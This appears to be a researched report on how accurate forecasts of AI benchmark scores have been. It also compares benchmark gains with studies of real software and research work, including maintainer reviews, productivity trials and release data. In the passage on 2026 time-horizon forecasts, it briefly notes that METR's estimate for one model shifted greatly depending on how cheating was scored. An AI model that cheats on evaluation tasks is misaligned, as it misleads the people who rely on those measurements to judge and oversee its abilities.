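The most informative record comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. The survey asked respondents to forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by 31 December 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, of whom 345 to 380 answered each benchmark question.

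Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench, made by METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
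|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Respondents as a group were roughly right about their own uncertainty, since close to 80% of their intervals contained the outcome. But only about 40% of respondents gave usable intervals. Because everyone predicted the same five numbers, one surprising result could also have made most of the intervals for that benchmark wrong.

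The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off, at 20 points too low. Epoch AI suspects, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, that many ignored the existing trend and simply thought the tasks were hard. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would invite scrutiny. The survey contributed to the error by giving the best score as 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

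**SWE-bench Verified** was the only one of the five benchmarks for which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents expected reasoning models to do especially well on code, and others argued that scores would rise quickly along the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and calls the shortfall slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty tasks had capped the score near 80%, and Claude Opus 5's later score of 97.0% supports that doubt.

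Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, only six points above the median forecast, but later corrected it to 72.6%, about 12 points above. The benchmark was also repaired in July 2025, so respondents had been predicting scores on a test that no longer existed in the same form.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was the most accurate, but this was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The announcement raised the median forecast for the following year by about 40 points, from about 30 points too low to about 10 points too high. Combining the forecasts from before and after the announcement gave a median close to the outcome.

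Even after o3, informed people disagreed about what would come next. Epoch AI's analyst expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He now thinks he read too much into one jump. He had also assumed that models would solve nearly all the "graduate level" problems before the "research level" ones, but the tiers didn't predict so neatly which problems models could solve.

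The **RE-Bench** forecast almost exactly matched the recorded outcome of 1.13, but that outcome is uncertain. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher.

These respondents don't represent AI researchers or the public. AI Digest found most of them through social media and its newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this did not predict benchmark scores significantly better or worse than the rest. Respondents were much further off on the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

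### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Specialists have recently been less accurate than AI Digest's respondents. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%, and the forecast for 2030 came true about five years early.

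The size of this error is less certain than its direction. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had each solved one problem. The forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. The chance that at least one model does so is higher, because the forecast was for the best result among many models. Forecasters who predict the top score on a small test should allow for luck.

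The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also look low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a task a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

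The experts' figure implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, as it did before 2024. By the time of the forecast, it was doubling about every four months. Their longer forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings, which would take until early 2027 at the faster pace, but the median expert gave 2030. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but growth had not slowed by May.

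Individual forecasters had similar trouble. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported that year would be 24 hours. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her forecast already seemed clearly too low by early March. Whether it turns out to be too low may depend on how METR scores cheating, a choice that greatly changed its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

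Checks made before the end of the year are biased towards finding forecasts that were too low. A record score can only rise, so a forecast can be proved too low in March, but it can't be proved too high until 31 December. We therefore know from the early results for 2026 that some forecasts were too low, but not what share were. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, ran a new survey in January 2026, and its end-of-year results will give a fairer sample.

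### Predicting the size of the next record

A statistical formula can be tested on far more cases than human judgement can in surveys. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks from Papers With Code, up to November 2021. They took the idea from speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible. The improvements in speedrunning world records shrink according to a power law.

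For AI benchmarks, they measured each improvement as a change in log-odds and fitted:

ln(size of improvement number t) = α + β ln t + random error

α varies between benchmarks but clusters around a shared average, so the estimate for a benchmark with few records can use data from the others. The average α is −1.55 and β is −0.57. A typical first improvement is therefore about 0.21 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 55%. A typical tenth improvement is about 0.06, which would raise the same 50% score to just over 51%.

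Erdil and Sevilla tested the formula on 254 benchmarks by hiding the last improvement on each and predicting its size. The mean absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a baseline that always predicts no change. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, the figures were 16.9% and 24.0%. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, so the data don't establish that they follow a power law.

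The baseline was easy to beat because it predicted no change, and every test case was an actual improvement. The formula also doesn't predict when the next record will arrive, which is needed to forecast a benchmark's score next year. Erdil and Sevilla did predict timing for speedruns, and their error eight weeks ahead was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change. They did not repeat this for AI benchmarks, which had at most 14 records each.

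The top of the formula's 95% range for the size of the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements ten times larger than recent ones are possible but rare, at about one in fifty. Minerva's jump on MATH came after their data ended. Under the formula, a jump that large would have had a chance of roughly 2%, even counting only Minerva's single-answer score.

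"Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning" also found that improvements on AI benchmarks shrank more slowly than improvements in speedrunning records, and saw no sign that benchmark scores were approaching a ceiling. Scores rose rapidly in the following years, which is consistent with that. But the finding is an average over hundreds of benchmarks, so it can't be used to tell which ones will stall.

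### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

A much more ambitious forecast starts from one benchmark's curve and continues to AI systems that can replace programmers. It supports *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, worked with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They define this as a system that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, while being much faster and cheaper. Their preferred method has three steps:

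1. Predict when the best score on five of the RE-Bench tasks will reach 1.5, roughly what the best human would achieve on each.
2. List the ways in which real work is harder than RE-Bench, and estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each gap represents.
3. Shorten the total to allow for AI systems speeding up AI research along the way.

The initial prediction came from a logistic curve fitted to the record scores. The ceiling could not be estimated from the data, so it was assumed to be about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The record at the time, about 0.6, was 30% of that ceiling, and a score of 1.5 would be 75% of it. The curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

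The gap estimates, in months, were as follows. Each figure is a forecaster's median, and the totals are simple sums.

| Gap between RE-Bench and real work | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests or scores to guide the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
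| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These estimates rest on much thinner evidence than the curve. For work without tests or scores, Lifland looked at how much worse models score on RE-Bench when they can't make repeated attempts and keep the best one, then adjusted the result by intuition. His 80% interval ran from less than one month to 45 months. The resulting median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder were 2027 from Jurkovic, 2028 from Lifland and 2032 from FutureSearch. All three had the same benchmark data, so the five-year spread comes from judgement.

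### The dispute over the method

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous physicist, objected to every stage of the forecast. When titotal fitted a logistic curve to the RE-Bench scores without assuming a ceiling, the curve levelled off almost immediately, as if models had nearly finished improving. Lifland and Jurkovic had reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date for reaching a score of 1.5 by only about half a year. But every ceiling they mentioned was above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the score would never reach 1.5.

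The critique also found that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. It used each forecaster's own range for the date RE-Bench would reach 1.5. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Finally, titotal argued that nobody can check guesses about the gaps, because they involve a technology that doesn't exist yet.

The most general objection is that METR's time-horizon series then had only 11 data points. The critique shows six curves that arguably fit these points, if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of them. Depending on the curve, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranges from within a year to never.

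Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted some of this and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that they should have explained that the RE-Bench dates included personal adjustments, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They defended the assumed ceiling, arguing that a curve that levelled off at about 0.5 made no sense when human experts' solutions already scored 1.0. They also argued that a forecaster should include important factors even without data on them, and that theirs was the least bad model available. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks much of the dispute is about how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal's standard was too strict in several places.

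Later scores partly support both sides. The record was 1.13 by the end of 2025, so the authors were right to reject a ceiling of 0.5. But they relied on knowledge of the tasks, and titotal's point was that the ceiling can't be inferred from the scores alone. If the ceiling is 2.0, extrapolating the rise from 0.6 to 1.13 during 2025 gives a score of 1.5 in autumn 2026, in line with the original curve. No comparable check exists for the gaps, which account for most of the forecast.

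Soon after publication, in an update dated May 2025, Lifland moved his median for this method from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095. The largest cause of the change was a new treatment of diminishing returns in research, not a new benchmark score.

### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a gain that the scenario predicted would take 12 months would take about 18. If the pace continued, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027.

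The 65% depends on how the predictions are grouped. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gets between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions. The authors prefer the lower figures. The prediction about how much AI tools speed up coding came out at only 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors says this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how large the speed-up was, rather than because it had grown slowly.

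The project's staff also overestimated progress on some benchmarks in AI Digest's survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. One did worst on the SWE-bench Verified question and the other two on the RE-Bench question, and all three had predicted too much progress on those benchmarks. They still forecast better than most respondents, even though their published scenario predicted faster progress than occurred.

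The group has since tried a method that doesn't start from a benchmark. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) assumes that the speed-up from AI coding tools, minus one, grows exponentially. This measure is closer to real work than a benchmark score is, but its starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2, and the evidence he considers ranges from 1.04 to 4. Subtracting one gives a range of 0.04 to 3, a factor of 75, or about six doublings.

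### How far ahead extrapolation has worked

In AI Digest's survey, the median one-year forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages were off by an average of 10 points. Assuming no change from the scores shown to respondents would have given an average error of 40 points, or 34 if FrontierMath started from o3's 24%. The forecasts were clearly better than this baseline, but the baseline is weak and the comparison covers only four benchmarks in a single year.

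A logistic curve through two known scores is a harder baseline to beat, and is available for two of the benchmarks. On OSWorld, the best score was 12.2% when the benchmark came out in April 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.0% that October. The curve through these points reaches 59% in December 2025, close to the median forecast of 60% and well below the actual score of 72.6%. Moving the October score down or up by one standard error changes the curve's prediction to 48% or 69%.

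On SWE-bench Verified, extending a curve through GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 and the 55% record in early December gives about 95% by the end of 2025. The actual result was 80.9%, so the curve was 14 points too high, while the median forecast missed by 7. The two starting scores came from different scaffolds, which may have made the trend look too steep. On these two benchmarks, human forecasts were at least as accurate as the extended curve, which was too high on this one and too low on the other.

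Formulas have beaten simple baselines only when forecasting a short way ahead. Erdil and Sevilla's formula predicts the next record but not its date, and their test of timing covered eight weeks of speedruns. Epoch AI compared curve shapes on forecasts six months ahead, but for broad measures of capability rather than single benchmarks.

Among forecasts made more than a year ahead, the clearest results are failures. Hypermind's forecasters predicted a score of 52% on MATH in 2025, but Minerva came within two points of that in 2022. GPT-5.2 reached the LiveCodeBench Pro score forecast for 2030 about five years early. Forecasts that are too low are the easiest long-range errors to detect, so these cases make them look more common than they are. But no long-range forecast described here has turned out to be accurate yet.

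A 10-point error in a forecast score puts the date off by less when scores rise quickly. The error amounts to between two and three months on a benchmark that takes 12 months to go from 25% to 75%, and six months on one that takes 30.

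## Studies of real work set against benchmark gains

AI systems have become more useful at work as their benchmark scores have risen, but studies of finished work find smaller gains than the scores suggest. Most of the evidence comes from software development. The main exception to this pattern of smaller gains is large programming jobs in which the AI can easily check its own progress. It does much better on those than its usual test results would predict.

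### What a test leaves out

Benchmark designers prefer self-contained tasks with a clear right answer that a computer can grade. Real software issues seldom come in that form. OpenAI notes that people write issues for one another and often settle the details in long discussions. A benchmark replaces those discussions with a fixed description and a set of tests, which is one reason some tests are faulty. Even sound tests don't cover the work of finding out what users want and keeping the code easy to maintain.

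The value of a higher score also depends on how long it takes to check the AI's answers. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, while briefing the AI and checking its result takes 20. If the result is wrong, the person does the task by hand. With a success rate of p:

expected time = 20 + (1 − p) × 60

The task takes 65 minutes on average at a success rate of 25%, slightly longer than without AI, and 35 minutes at 75%. If briefing the AI and checking its work take 50 minutes, the averages are 95 and 65 minutes, so even at 75% the person is still faster working alone.

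### Passing the tests and passing review

The most direct comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before merging it. METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what wrote each one. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025.

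Because maintainers don't always agree with one another, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

On average, the models passed the automated tests on about 56% of the tasks, but their adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points lower, at about 32%. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the problem. If the ratio between the two rates held, the acceptance rate would reach 25% when the test score was about 44%. It would never reach 75%, because even a perfect test score would mean an acceptance rate of only 57%.

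The ratio may change, though, and METR's data allow a rough estimate of how fast each measure is rising. The models' test scores on these tasks rose from 32% to 66%, or about 28 points a year along a fitted line. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. At those speeds, a 50-point rise would take about 21 months for test scores and 32 months for the acceptance rate.

The difference in speed is much less certain than the difference in level. Its standard error is 5.5 points a year. Counting only record-setting models shrinks the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The tests can also miss progress because they don't measure code quality, which METR found was the main way Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4.

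The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The low acceptance rate shows how much work remained after the tests passed, though some of it might have taken only a short exchange with a reviewer.

### Time saved in controlled trials

Randomised trials measure usefulness more directly, by comparing how long developers take with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. At the time, the best models could solve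 around half of SWE-bench Verified.

A second trial began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
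| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The frontier score on SWE-bench Verified passed 75% during the second trial. The simple formula above would predict a move from a slowdown to a time saving for such a climb. But both intervals in the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

The main problem is that developers had come to depend on AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One avoided any issue that he expected to take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The trial therefore lacks many of the cases in which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity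 experiment* (2026), a forum reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

These developers may also gain less than most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Productivity rose by 26% on average, but junior developers accounted for most of the gain. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

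### From code written to software released

Finishing one task sooner doesn't always lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

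Three generations of tools arrived during the study. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved code changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended took it to 180%. Releases, or versions published for others to use, rose by only 30%.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern inside companies. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all.

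| Measure | Demirer and colleagues, all three kinds of tool | Chen and Stratton, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many | +30% |
| Commits | +180% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +150% | +23% |
| Projects worked on | +50% | Not reported |
| Releases | +30% | Not reported |
| Completed work items | Not reported | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out |

The effects on code are smaller in the second study partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including staff who made little use of the tools. They trace the missing output to code review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports their finding that the average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, and that reviewers left 35% more comments on each change.

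Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck with a production formula in which code and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An illustrative version with one stage and equal weights is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and review effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Once review is the bottleneck, a better coding model adds almost nothing to output unless it also reduces the need for review.

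Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces from mid-2025, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and it can't measure quality directly. It also isn't a randomised trial, although similar tests on non-AI tools helped to check the method.

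### Open-ended research

Scores on benchmarks of AI research have also risen quickly. But a benchmark such as RE-Bench gives the AI a score to improve, while researchers often have to choose what to measure.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested that part of the job with questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper worth publishing. The original researchers then reviewed the result.

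The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with practical matters, such as a bug in the scaffold. This was better than expected, as nine of eleven collaborators had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study.

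Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes a poor scaffold a less likely explanation. Still, two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. The result is also weak evidence about routine research, where better engineering may be most of what a team needs.

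OpenAI has released data on how well AI handles research tasks inside the company. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam interprets the data as showing little progress. By his reading, the 80% time horizon stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026, whereas doubling every four months would have raised it to about 42 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that the horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend had implied.

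Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours on METR's tasks in May, about twelve times the 15-minute figure. The two figures come from different companies' models as well as different tasks, so the messiness of real work doesn't explain the whole gap. A flat horizon could also hide some progress if OpenAI's researchers gave AI harder tasks of the same length as the AI improved.

Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on the company's internal progress, which sped up in late 2025. METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. That estimate relies on Anthropic's private capability index and other unpublished data, so outsiders can't easily test it against Naam's reading.

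### When tests understate ability

Standard tests can also make AI look less capable than it is. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one researcher estimates that 50% time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's suite. He had previously expected them to be only about four times as long. He put the horizon of public models in March 2026 on these tasks at between a month and several years.

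Part of the evidence comes from his own trials, in which he gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, along with an hour or two of written guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. He doesn't name the projects, so nobody else can check the estimate.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, provides more open evidence. A model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run, without seeing the source code. AI has rebuilt a text converter whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. One of the benchmark's developers guesses this would take an unaided engineer several weeks, but no one has timed a person doing it. In early runs, the best systems did not finish the hardest programs, which have around 100,000 lines.

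### How ease of checking could explain both findings

An AI that can check its own work can recover from mistakes that would otherwise ruin a long task. If each step of a task has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the AI has a 50% chance of completing about 14 steps. If it can find and fix nine out of ten of those mistakes, the chance of a fatal one falls to 0.5% a step, and its horizon grows tenfold to about 138 steps, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

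Easy checking also helps during training, which may be one reason that recent acceleration has been clearest in mathematics and programming. Redwood Research therefore separates three kinds of task:

- On some tasks, the AI can check its own progress as it works. MirrorCode is an example, since the AI can compare its program's output with the original's.
- On others, an examiner can grade the result automatically but the AI can't see the tests. SWE-bench Verified fits this description.
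- The rest are hard for anyone to check, such as whether a research question has a convincing answer.

A researcher at Redwood Research thinks the performance gap between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two. This would explain how a benchmark score can overstate an AI's value to maintainers or researchers and still understate what it can do on a well-specified program. He also estimates that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are two to three times shorter than on METR's suite. Combined with his factor of 20, that makes them 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easily checked tasks. That gap equals five to six doublings, or about two years of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

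But the difficulty of checking work can't be the whole explanation. Redwood Research also describes an AI research task that was easy to check but already well optimised, where the agents made only about a week's progress because they struggled to find good ideas. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents failed to act on them. Both AI papers were bad, so we can't tell from the study whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

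### The same work with successive models

Many of these results describe models that developers have since replaced. The newest model METR's maintainers reviewed was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026. By September, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified. The earlier studies can't show how many of its changes maintainers would merge, or whether companies will reorganise code review now that writing code takes less work. Data on finished work may therefore not distinguish slow adoption from a lack of ability.

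Giving successive models the same piece of real work avoids part of this problem. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Some of its methods are used well beyond the competition. METR started its agents from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and compared their improvements with what people could achieve for the same money. Human contributors need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement.

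GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across all the models, METR estimates that agents could match the results of human work up to a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000, the price of about 20 hours of human work. Only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to merge by the competition maintainer's standards. METR tested the agents working alone, so the results don't include any further progress people could make with an agent's help.
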